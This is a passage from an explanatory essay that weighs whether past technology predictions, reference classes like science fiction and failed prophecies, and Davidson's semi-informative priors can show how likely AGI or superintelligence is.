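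Most of Lanier's essay is about the harm this way of thinking does, and he could be right about that even if superintelligence arrived next year. The translators' complaint, for example, would be just as fair. But people often use the comparison as taw did, to argue that the belief is false because similar beliefs have been false.

Judging that argument requires knowing why religious predictions failed. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and many of his followers later settled on October 22, 1844. They were wrong because numbers in an ancient text have no connection to what happens in the nineteenth century, not because of what they predicted. If astronomers of the time had measured a large comet's orbit and found that it would hit the Earth, they would also have been predicting the end of days, and people should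 have listened to them.

So a resemblance in content, such as a great power arriving and changing everything, is very weak evidence that a belief is false. The first atomic bomb test was code-named Trinity, and the name's religious overtones had no effect on whether the bomb worked.

It matters more if people came to hold the beliefs in similar ways. If someone expects superintelligence because all their friends do, or because they badly want to live forever, their confidence shouldn't persuade anyone else. The same goes for someone who moves the date after every failed prediction without becoming less certain, as some religious groups have done. But these flaws don't weaken evidence that outsiders can check, such as a computer-checked proof.

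Lanier also had a better argument that doesn't depend on religion. Some people expected to understand the brain soon because progress was accelerating, and he answered that acceleration shows little if nobody knows how far away the goal is. That was a strong objection in 2014, but it is weaker for AI now that AI has come most of the way to the level of human experts on several measures. Still, nobody knows how far beyond that level superintelligence is.

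### No class, or electricity

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that AI risk has no suitable class. They rank predictions by how well past cases predict the outcome. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of someone's risk of a car accident might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Greece leaving the euro would have been harder to classify, since it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. They consider human extinction from AI much harder still. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose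 control of it.

A good theory can sometimes replace past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to estimate the chance of a large one because they understand how size and frequency are related. AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with excellent forecasting records.

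Forecasters' track records may not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A forecaster could therefore greatly overstate the probability of rare dangers and still have an excellent record.

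They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities, especially policies that restrict people's freedom. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly should be able to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, and a guess isn't enough to do that. They don't object to forecasting the risk as an academic exercise, or to forecasting nearer milestones such as AI's effects on jobs.

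Narayanan and Kapoor are right that numerical risk estimates are much less solid than they look. But that uncertainty doesn't favour either side of the debate. They also wrote that restricting AI development was "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and one of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommended policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader answered that policies should also help if it is high. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vaguer one, and a government that does nothing is still acting on that estimate.

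A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) did choose a class. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they group AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal even though both transformed society. They object to treating AI like a separate species.

This doesn't flatly contradict what they wrote in 2024, because they use electricity as a guide to how technology spreads, not as a source of probabilities. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them, and businesses may likewise need a long time to reorganise around AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. Effects can be gradual at first and still lead to something new. The reply accepts that many of the policy conclusions may be right for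 other reasons.

The objection seems fair. Slow adoption, like Brooks's time scales, matters more for jobs than for AI risk. Unlike AI, electricity also can't make plans. Whether that difference matters depends on how much freedom people give AI systems to act, and we can't learn that from the history of electric motors.

### Superintelligence in five classes

The easiest way to see the effect of choosing a class is to place superintelligence in several. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Davidson, used past cases to estimate when AGI would arrive. Its reviewers suggested a class of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. Davidson gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.

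| Class | How the other members turned out | Reason to doubt that superintelligence fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient ambitions | Nearly all unachieved, except flying to the Moon | For most of their history nobody had a science to work with |
| Technology that "isn't even remotely here" | Very few successes, according to taw | AI can do far more now than in 2010 |
| Goals of a serious scientific field | Many successes, often after several decades | It may be much harder than the field's other goals |
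| Electricity and the internet | Both arrived, then spread over decades | Neither acts on its own, and people chose them after they had succeeded |
| Jumps in growth | Each led to much faster growth | There are only about four, and they are very different |

The ancient ambitions are the closest of these to the warp-drive comparison. People have long imagined artificial minds, as in the Greek stories about Talos, a bronze giant who guarded Crete. The record of such ambitions looks discouraging, because only one of the reviewers' six examples has clearly happened, a base rate of about 17 percent.

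But the success rate depends on which ambitions are listed, not just on evidence about AI, and this list leaves out some ancient ones that people have achieved. The Greeks also told of Daedalus, who flew on wings he had made. Adding human flight, speaking to someone hundreds of miles away and getting rid of smallpox raises the rate to four in nine, or 44 percent. Also adding invisibility, controlling the weather and talking with the dead lowers it to four in twelve, or 33 percent.

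Part of the problem is that ambitions stop seeming "crazy-hard" once people achieve them. Flying seemed crazy for thousands of years but no longer does, so a list of crazy ambitions made today will consist mostly of failures. A list of world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the ones that never worked.

### How to choose

The simplest protection against this is to define the class before looking at how its members turned out. A researcher could decide to count every goal that appears in a text written before 1500 and that nobody had reached by 1800. Someone who doesn't know what the list is for could then search for examples before anyone marks the successes. The definition would still be a choice, but the researcher couldn't adjust it to get the desired answer. Recording when serious work on each goal began would also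 help. People imagined trips to the Moon for many centuries, but landed there just 43 years after Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926.

A carefully defined class can still be irrelevant, so its members should also share whatever caused their successes or failures. This is Roko's point about hidden features, and Bartha applies the same test to a single analogy. The ancient ambitions do poorly on this test because they faced different obstacles. The obstacle to teleporters is the number of atoms in a body, and the obstacle to making gold is cost. Travel to the Moon required more powerful engines, which engineers eventually built.

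The main doubts about superintelligence are whether necessary ideas are missing and whether progress will continue, so fission and fusion power are much closer matches than teleporters. Fission took nine years from Szilard's idea to a reactor, while fusion still supplies no electricity after more than seventy years of work. These cases leave the timing of superintelligence very uncertain, but they give no reason to treat it as impossible.

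The right comparison also depends on which claim is in dispute. A forecaster could use fusion power to estimate when superintelligence might arrive, but would learn nothing from it about whether anyone could switch a superintelligence off.

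## How often predicted technologies have arrived

The LessWrong user taw called the success rate of predictions about distant technology "ridiculously tiny" but didn't count any. Researchers who checked old predictions have mostly found that 30 to 50 percent came true. That rate is much higher than the reputation of such predictions suggests, but it is too low for forecasters to sound certain.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

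In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight technical experts grade the list on a five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a remarkable prediction that came true.
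2. Okay: a good prediction that came true.
3. Not Yet: it might still happen.
4. Oops: just wrong.
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent were. The best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The worst went to cheap missile defence, nuclear explosives for mining and digging, and two predictions of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years.

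Albright's rule was strict. If five judges gave a prediction a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, the average would be about 2.4 and the prediction would fail. A technology that arrived in 2003 would also fail, as would one that never arrives. So the share of these innovations that people eventually build should be higher than 45 percent. But it is hard to know how impressive 45 percent is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected.

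Kahn and Wiener were too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that the innovations on their main list were very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser wondered whether they had meant something weaker, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83 percent, so they must have thought each innovation on the main list was more likely than that.

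Albright sorted the list of predictions into nine fields. Those about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, and no other field did better than 50 percent. Albright attributes this higher accuracy to long-running trends in the underlying technology. Better components made more complex uses possible, and falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trends going.

Older predictions had a similar record. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions Americans made in that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise hardly improved accuracy. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a sceptic can't assume that predicting little change is safer.

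Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than they predicted the technology itself. The claims that superintelligence would be dangerous and that it would be harmless are both predictions about effects, so this record is a reason to be less sure of either.

### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection was that people who make such sweeping predictions are nearly always wrong. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky explains that he asked the consultancy Arb Research to test this by checking predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Their fame came from entertaining stories,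 so it didn't depend on their predictions having been right.

Arb ignored the stories. It collected about a third of the three men's nonfiction, pulled out every prediction about technology it could find, and had contractors help score each one as right, wrong or ambiguous. The scorers also rated difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the ambiguous ones:

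| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere without knowing their location, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted, among other things, that nobody would have invented time travel.

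All three writers predicted what technology could do more accurately than how it would affect the economy or culture. Together, they were right about 51 percent of the time on capabilities and 35 percent on effects, which fits what Wise found for an earlier period.

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, and concludes that the three were mediocre but not hopeless. That seems fair, though he had a stake in the answer and no benchmark. The scores are also uncertain. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually had to assume one, and 69 were ambiguous or near misses. Counting these as wrong would lower the combined success rate from 44 to 37 percent, and counting them as right would raise it to 52 percent.

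Two graders may also score the same prediction differently. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Arb and the model gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions they both scored. The model's scores were generally harsher.

People disagree much more about the record of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity. Karnofsky reports that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, but those about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right. Admirers have credited Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy on another list, while a stricter check of the same list found 7 percent. Equally strict grading gave two other professional futurists, Patrick Dixon and Michio Kaku, 10 percent and 3 percent. Such low scores partly reflect a habit of applying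 one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject. But because Kurzweil's 86 and 7 percent scores are for the same list, the gap must come mostly from different standards for what counts as coming true.

Vague wording also makes old forecasts hard to judge. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. He wanted to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and commissioned a new study, but decided that the old forecasts could teach him little. Most forecasters hadn't said how confident they were, and many had no reason to expect that anyone would check.

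### Computers and flying cars

In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that some fields did much better than others because they needed less energy. The energy available to each American grew by about 2 percent a year for about two centuries. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s assumed that this growth would continue, but it stopped in the 1970s. Hall finds that the predictions that failed were mostly the ones that needed a lot of energy, such as flying cars and space colonies. Talent and money moved into computing, which needed much less.

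The physicist Jim Kakalios told Big Think's *What Science Fiction Got Wrong* that writers had expected a revolution in energy but got one in information. *Technological predictions* reviews forecasts from 1903 to 1970 and finds that the most ambitious communications device in them was an expensive "television phone". Its author suspects that many of the failed predictions could have come true with better sources of energy.

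Kahn and Wiener's list is a fairer test of Hall's claim than his own examples, because he didn't choose its entries. The success of the computing predictions supports him. But hibernation was one of the worst failures, even though a hibernating person uses less energy than one who is awake. Health, materials and lifestyle also did much worse than computing, though few inventions in those fields need huge amounts of power. So there is good evidence that computing predictions did best, but weaker evidence that energy-intensive ones did worst. A proper test would need someone to rate how much energy each invention required without knowing whether it had arrived.

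Even if the pattern is real, energy may not be the cause. Hall blames regulation and a growing fear of energy, and says there is no technological or economic reason why people shouldn't have flying cars now. By 1933 one company had built an aircraft that could land almost vertically, fold its rotor blades, drive down the street and park in a garage. But *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2020), a review with the same title as Hall's book, suggests that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong. A computer that crashes usually just needs restarting. Machines that use a lot of energy also tend to be dangerous, so it is difficult to tell whether the energy use or the danger held them back.

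AI belongs mainly to computing, the field with the best record. This weakens comparisons with Martian cities and warp drives, which belong to one of the most disappointing fields. But superintelligence is a much bigger leap than the office computers and satellite broadcasts that Kahn and Wiener predicted correctly, so it would be a mistake to apply their 80 percent success rate to it. The largest AI systems also need a lot of electricity, and a shortage could slow their development.

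Some computing forecasts have been far too low. In 1972 John Kemeny, who co-invented the programming language BASIC, correctly predicted huge computer networks within a decade. He also thought it reasonable to assume, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, that computers would be only ten times as fast by 1990, but they improved much more than that.

### Two convincing lists

People who argue about AI without using scored records tend to use lists like these:

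| Dismissed, but it arrived | Promised, but it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|
| Powered flight. In October 1903 The New York Times suggested that it might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. | Flying cars for everyone. Magazines and cartoons of the mid-twentieth century treated them as the obvious next step. |
| The Moon landing. In 1920 the same newspaper mocked Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum. | Molecular assemblers. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules in place one by one. |
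| Nuclear power. Rutherford called it moonshine in 1933. | Human hibernation. Kahn and Wiener thought it very likely by 2000. |

Clarke named two mistakes that explain the column on the left. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the facts they need but won't accept what those facts imply. By 1903, for example, people had flown gliders and built light engines. In a failure of imagination, forecasters reason correctly from what they know, but nobody has yet discovered the fact that matters. Rutherford, for example, knew nothing of chain reactions. *The Future Wants to Know*, a review of Hall's book, asks which of the two mistakes explains the missing flying cars.

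These ideas are useful, but both describe people who expected too little. They don't cover Clarke's own mistake about Mars, which was to expect too much. Someone who learns only these two ideas could come to think that every sceptic is as wrong as Rutherford was.

Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on selected examples. People who think it is possible list forecasts that now look brilliant, and people who think it is hopeless list embarrassing ones. Both lists are accurate, and either could go on for pages. If half of 200 predictions came true, someone could pick ten hits to argue that forecasting works or ten misses to argue that it doesn't.

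Failed predictions are often easier to remember than successful ones. People still find a family in a flying car funny sixty years later, but they rarely mention Asimov's prediction of telephones with screens because those are now ordinary. Popular Mechanics reviewed the predictions it had printed between 1902 and 1969 and called the result "The Future That Never Was", although *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* points out that only some of them had failed. People even remember predictions that may never have been made. Thomas Watson of IBM is famous for saying that the world needed about five computers, but nobody has found good evidence that he said it.

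In *Eighty-two named predictions*, Cuth (2026) collected confident technology predictions that named a year, most of which missed. Cuth concludes that even very smart people consistently underestimate how long hard technologies take. That could well be true, but a hand-picked collection can't establish it, however long, because predictions that came true on time are less interesting to collect and so more likely to be left out. Albright and Arb avoided this problem by scoring every prediction on a list or in a set of writings.

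### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

AI also has a long record of failed predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. The predictions contradicted each other, and most commonly put it 15 to 25 years away. Brooks had this study in mind in 2014 when he wrote that people just guess.

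Brooks also repeated the study's claim that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. That claim rested on a spreadsheet mistake, which Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The public data hadn't divided people into experts and non-experts, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. So the study doesn't show whether experts have any special knowledge of the subject.

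The sample may also make researchers look more optimistic than they were. It apparently counted a whole 1970s survey as one prediction, though the survey covered far more people than the public predictions of the time. Most respondents thought human-level AI would take at least until 2014. People who expect a breakthrough soon also have more reason to announce it than people who expect nothing for decades.

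The predictions were also about different events. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* found that some people meant a nearly perfect replica of a human, while others meant software that could do a person's job for less money, and some required consciousness. Two people could therefore give dates thirty years apart and still agree about what machines would be able to do.

These failures are good evidence against trusting predicted dates but poor evidence that human-level AI is impossible. If it arrives in 2040, and somebody has said every year since 1960 that it was 20 years away, then everyone who said so before 2020 was wrong about the date even though the technology does arrive. People who said in 2012, when the study came out, that it was 15 to 25 years away meant 2027 to 2037, so they haven't been wrong yet.

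Technology in general may follow the same pattern. *Futurism's Track Record* reports that futurists who respected known physics were often right about what would be feasible but tended to expect it too soon. Educated people in general almost always underestimated what would become feasible. These are one reader's impressions after tracking down many old predictions, and they haven't been scored as Albright's list was. If they are right, a critic has much better grounds for doubting a predicted date for superintelligence than for doubting that anyone can build it.

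Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, looked closely at a few well-known cases, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They found that models did better than expert judgment and that experts were generally overconfident, as sceptics such as Dreyfus can be too.

More recent forecasts are easier to score because they cover shorter periods. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions for the following year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. It did better at predicting the technology and its builders than at predicting governments and business deals. The score is respectable because the report deliberately avoids safe predictions, but it shows little about the accuracy of forecasts decades ahead.

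*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 had overestimated AI's progress. It adds that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable predictions.

Forecasters who have to answer a set list of questions can't select themselves in this way, and some of them made the opposite mistake of expecting too little progress. The 2022 tournament that produced the widely quoted estimates of extinction risk also asked about the near future. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions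 with known answers. Their records therefore don't settle which group's estimate of extinction risk to believe.

Extra detail doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested statistical models that estimated the chance of an advance in particular technical capabilities, with 2,393 predictions per model over 19 years. One model used only four measures of how each capability had advanced before. Adding twenty measures of the products on sale made its forecasts less accurate in most years and made its high probability estimates too high. This gives some support to the outside view, at least for capabilities with a long enough history to measure.

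### Does it matter that it sounds like science fiction?

Many people find AI risk hard to take seriously because they first met it in films. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues that fictional AI can supply metaphors and thought experiments but not valid foresight, because writers design it to be dramatic. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that science fiction has predictive value for sudden changes, and mentions cyberspace and social media, which appeared in stories first. *Set Sail For Fail?* points out that many commonplace inventions were once science fiction, but still advises leaving the more fantastic scenarios out of explanations of AI risk because they put readers off.

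Grba is right that a story isn't evidence that something will happen. The critic's argument needs something stronger, which is that appearing in a story makes a technology less likely to arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows when that would be true. In its simplest form it is

new odds = old odds × (share of arriving technologies that fiction depicts ÷ share of failing technologies that fiction depicts)

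Take 1,000 proposed technologies, of which 400 will arrive and 600 never will. Before looking at any novels, the chance that one of them arrives is 40 percent. What the novels add depends on which technologies the writers picked:

| Fiction depicts | Depicted and arrive | Depicted and fail | Chance that a depicted technology arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of both groups | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| 30% of those that arrive, 60% of those that fail | 120 | 360 | 25% |
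| 60% of those that arrive, 30% of those that fail | 240 | 180 | 57% |

In the first row, the label "science fiction" doesn't change a technology's chance of arriving, even though most of the technologies in the novels fail. The label lowers that chance only if writers depict a larger share of the failures than of the successes, as in the second row. There, the chance falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, which is still far from ridiculous.

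The second row is probably the most realistic. A novelist who wants characters to reach another star before they die needs a warp drive, whether or not physics allows one, and novelists rarely write about mundane improvements such as better ball bearings. Many real inventions also took everyone by surprise. Clarke thought that nobody had imagined X-rays before their discovery. *Welcome to the Future* reproduces his list of inventions that people had long expected, which has about 17 entries, from submarines and telephones to telepathy and talking with the dead. Around eight of them, or nearly half, have arrived, if changing one element into another counts and military lasers don't count as death rays.

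The label "science fiction" also matters less once people know something about the technology. A physicist who has worked out how much negative energy a warp drive needs learns nothing more from its appearance in Star Trek. Likewise, what AI can already do is much better evidence about its future than Asimov's stories about robots.

Fiction is probably a worse guide to danger than to feasibility. Stories need conflict, so filmmakers favor machines that turn on their makers over machines that work as intended. They would do this whether or not real computers were going to be dangerous, so their films are not evidence for or against AI risk.

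## Turning past cases into a probability

Even if about half of old predictions came true, we still wouldn't know the chance that a particular technology will arrive in a particular decade. In 2021, Davidson tried to calculate that chance for AGI, in the report whose reviewers suggested the class of ancient ambitions. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Every year this person hears how much effort went into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what the machines can do. Davidson asked how likely AGI should have seemed to this person in 2021.

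The answer is a prior, an estimate someone makes before looking at some of the evidence. It was not meant to be a complete forecast, and its figures are now more than five years old. But the method shows which assumptions someone needs to turn past cases into a number, and comparisons with warp drives usually leave those assumptions out.

### Each year as a trial

Davidson treated each year of research as a trial with an unknown probability p of producing AGI. Each year without AGI is some evidence that p is small.

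The obvious way to estimate p is to divide the number of successes by the number of trials. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, this gives zero for anything that nobody has invented yet.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better rule. He asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only how many times it has risen before. He began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

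chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036.

The rule starts with probabilities that are too high. With no trials, the formula gives 1/2, so by this rule the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and someone who starts out far too hopeful will still be too hopeful after 64 failures. The result also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI within ten years rises to 99 percent.

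People make the same mistake when they guess that something will last about as long again as it already has. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for one month. Nobody should expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer.

His solution was to replace the 1/2 with a more sensible first-trial probability, which is the chance one would have given the project of succeeding in its first year, before seeing any failures. If that chance is 1/N, the estimate for the next trial is

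E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here n is the number of failures so far, and v is the number of "virtual successes", which determines how firmly one holds the original estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2 and v is 1.

Suppose a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, she should lower it to 1/12 (with v = 1). If she first put it at 1/50, she should lower it only to 1/60, because she already expected rain to be rare.

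The choice of v matters when there are many failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, a v of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 1/600, while a v of 10 lowers it only to 1/105. Davidson thought the first drop was too large and the second too small, so he preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

Setting v to 1 also makes the arithmetic easy. The chance of failing k more times in a row is

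(N − 1 + n)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … 

and so on for k terms. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the chance of succeeding at some point in the next k years is

k / (N − 1 + n + k)

Davidson's central value of N for AGI was 300. Counting every year from 1956 to 2020 as a failure makes n equal to 65, so the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was 16/(299 + 65 + 16), which is 16/380, or 4.2 percent. (He counted 64 failures, which gives the same percentage after rounding.)

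### Where 1 in 300 came from

The first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input, and no experiment can measure it. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes:

| Class | Evidence or assumption | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 research aims, with a median of 75 years to completion | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
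| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten in progress, with less than half of one likely to arrive in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two so far | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has a chance of about 1/170 of being solved in the next year | About 1/170 | Least |

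With v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N means an even chance of success within N − 1 years. A median of 75 years would therefore suggest about 1/76, which is much more optimistic than Davidson's cautious estimate of 1/300. He went lower partly to correct for having drawn his 11 aims from successful fields. At 1/300, AGI has a 25 percent chance of being achieved within a century of work.

The technologies of 2020 were a check on the method. Many fields have ambitious goals, and if the model gave each of them a good chance, it would predict far more world-changing inventions than anyone expects. A common complaint about AGI is that its effects would be too enormous to be realistic. It is better to account for this complaint in the probability, through the class of transforming developments, than to treat it as a refutation. AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than transforming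 developments of all kinds combined, so if those are rare, AGI's yearly chance must be small.

The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and said others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

### The result in 2021

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960 and they had far better computers. Davidson therefore also ran the model with two other definitions of a trial. With a trial defined as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI, the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8 percent. It was about 15 percent when a trial was a 1 percent increase in the most computing anyone had used to develop an AI system.

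He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30 percent and the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then moved some weight away from the versions that had made AGI by 2020 most likely. The final estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Pessimistic inputs lowered it to 1 percent and optimistic ones raised it to 18 percent.

Some of those inputs were soon out of date. His cautious forecast was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 had already cost more than that. On the other hand, Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his 8 percent estimate would fall to 4.6 percent.

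Someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 should have lowered it only to about 1/1064 by 2020, after decades of failed attempts to build AGI. Those failures are a popular argument against AGI, but they hardly change this estimate. A probability as low as 1 percent of AGI by 2036 comes almost entirely from having thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, but this long history does little to lower the estimated chance of AGI, because technology advanced very slowly for most of it. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, all the centuries before 1956 added up to only 139 modern years, and including them lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 percent to 3.1 percent. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would give only about 0.2 percent. A sceptic therefore needs a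 reason to think AGI is extraordinarily hard, not just a long record of failure.

### AGI and a warp drive in the same formula

The same formula works for a warp drive, so we can compare warp drives with AGI over the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The calculation assumes that nobody will have built AGI by the end of 2026. Some people, including Jensen Huang, dispute that, and if they are right, the arrival of AGI no longer needs predicting.

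For AGI, each year from 1956 to 2026 counts as a failure, for a total of 71. If AGI is possible, the chance that it is developed during the decade is 10/(299 + 71 + 10), or 2.6 percent. Suppose we start, like Davidson, with a 10 percent probability that AGI is impossible. An impossible technology is certain to fail every year, while a possible one with these inputs had an 81 percent chance (299/370) of failing 71 times in a row. The failures therefore raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 10 to 12 percent. Multiplying 2.6 percent by the 88 percent probability that AGI is possible gives about 2.3 percent.

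Nobody seems to have made a serious estimate for warp drives, so the inputs here are only illustrative. The start date is 1994, when Alcubierre published his design. The first-trial probability is 1/3000, about the lowest that Davidson thought anyone could easily justify for AGI. The initial probability that a warp drive is impossible is 90 percent, because it seems to need negative energy.

| | AGI | Warp drive (illustrative) |
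|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/300 | 1/3000 |
| Failures by the end of 2026 | 71 | 33 |
| Chance in 2027–2036 if possible | 10/380 = 2.6% | 10/3042 = 0.33% |
| Initial probability that it is impossible | 10% | 90% |
| The same after the failures | 12% | 90% |
| Chance in 2027–2036 | 2.3% | 0.03% |

AGI comes out about 70 times as likely as a warp drive, almost entirely because of two inputs. AGI's higher first-trial probability makes it about eight times as likely, and its lower chance of being impossible multiplies that by about nine. The track record slightly favours the warp drive, because it has failed for fewer years. With AGI's first-trial probability and 10 percent chance of impossibility, a warp drive would have a 2.6 percent chance of arriving in the decade, slightly higher than AGI's.

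So the formula can't show that AGI is unlike a warp drive. The reasons for giving them different inputs have to come from other evidence, such as the existence of human brains and the calculations about negative energy. Someone who thinks the two technologies are comparable can give AGI the warp drive's inputs and get about 0.03 percent for both. But they then have to explain why AGI is 90 percent likely to be impossible, which is much harder than defending a one-line comparison.

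### Messiahs, alchemy and Mars

The model never gives a zero unless someone is certain that the event is impossible, so one could accuse it of taking any crazy event seriously. Davidson considered this charge, using the coming of the Messiah and the discovery of the philosopher's stone as examples. He replied that such events need very different inputs:

- No serious scientific field has them as a central aim, so their first-trial probability should be lower.
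- People have been trying to turn lead into gold for many centuries, so there are more failures to count.
- Few people work on them now, while the number of AI researchers and the computing they use have grown quickly.
- Most experts think AGI is possible in principle, and humans show that general intelligence can exist. The crazy events usually have no such support.

He treated a colony on Mars differently. People would see one coming years ahead, so the lack of preparations rules it out for the near future, whatever probability the formula gives. He thought the model might still help predict when clear signs of a coming colony will appear.

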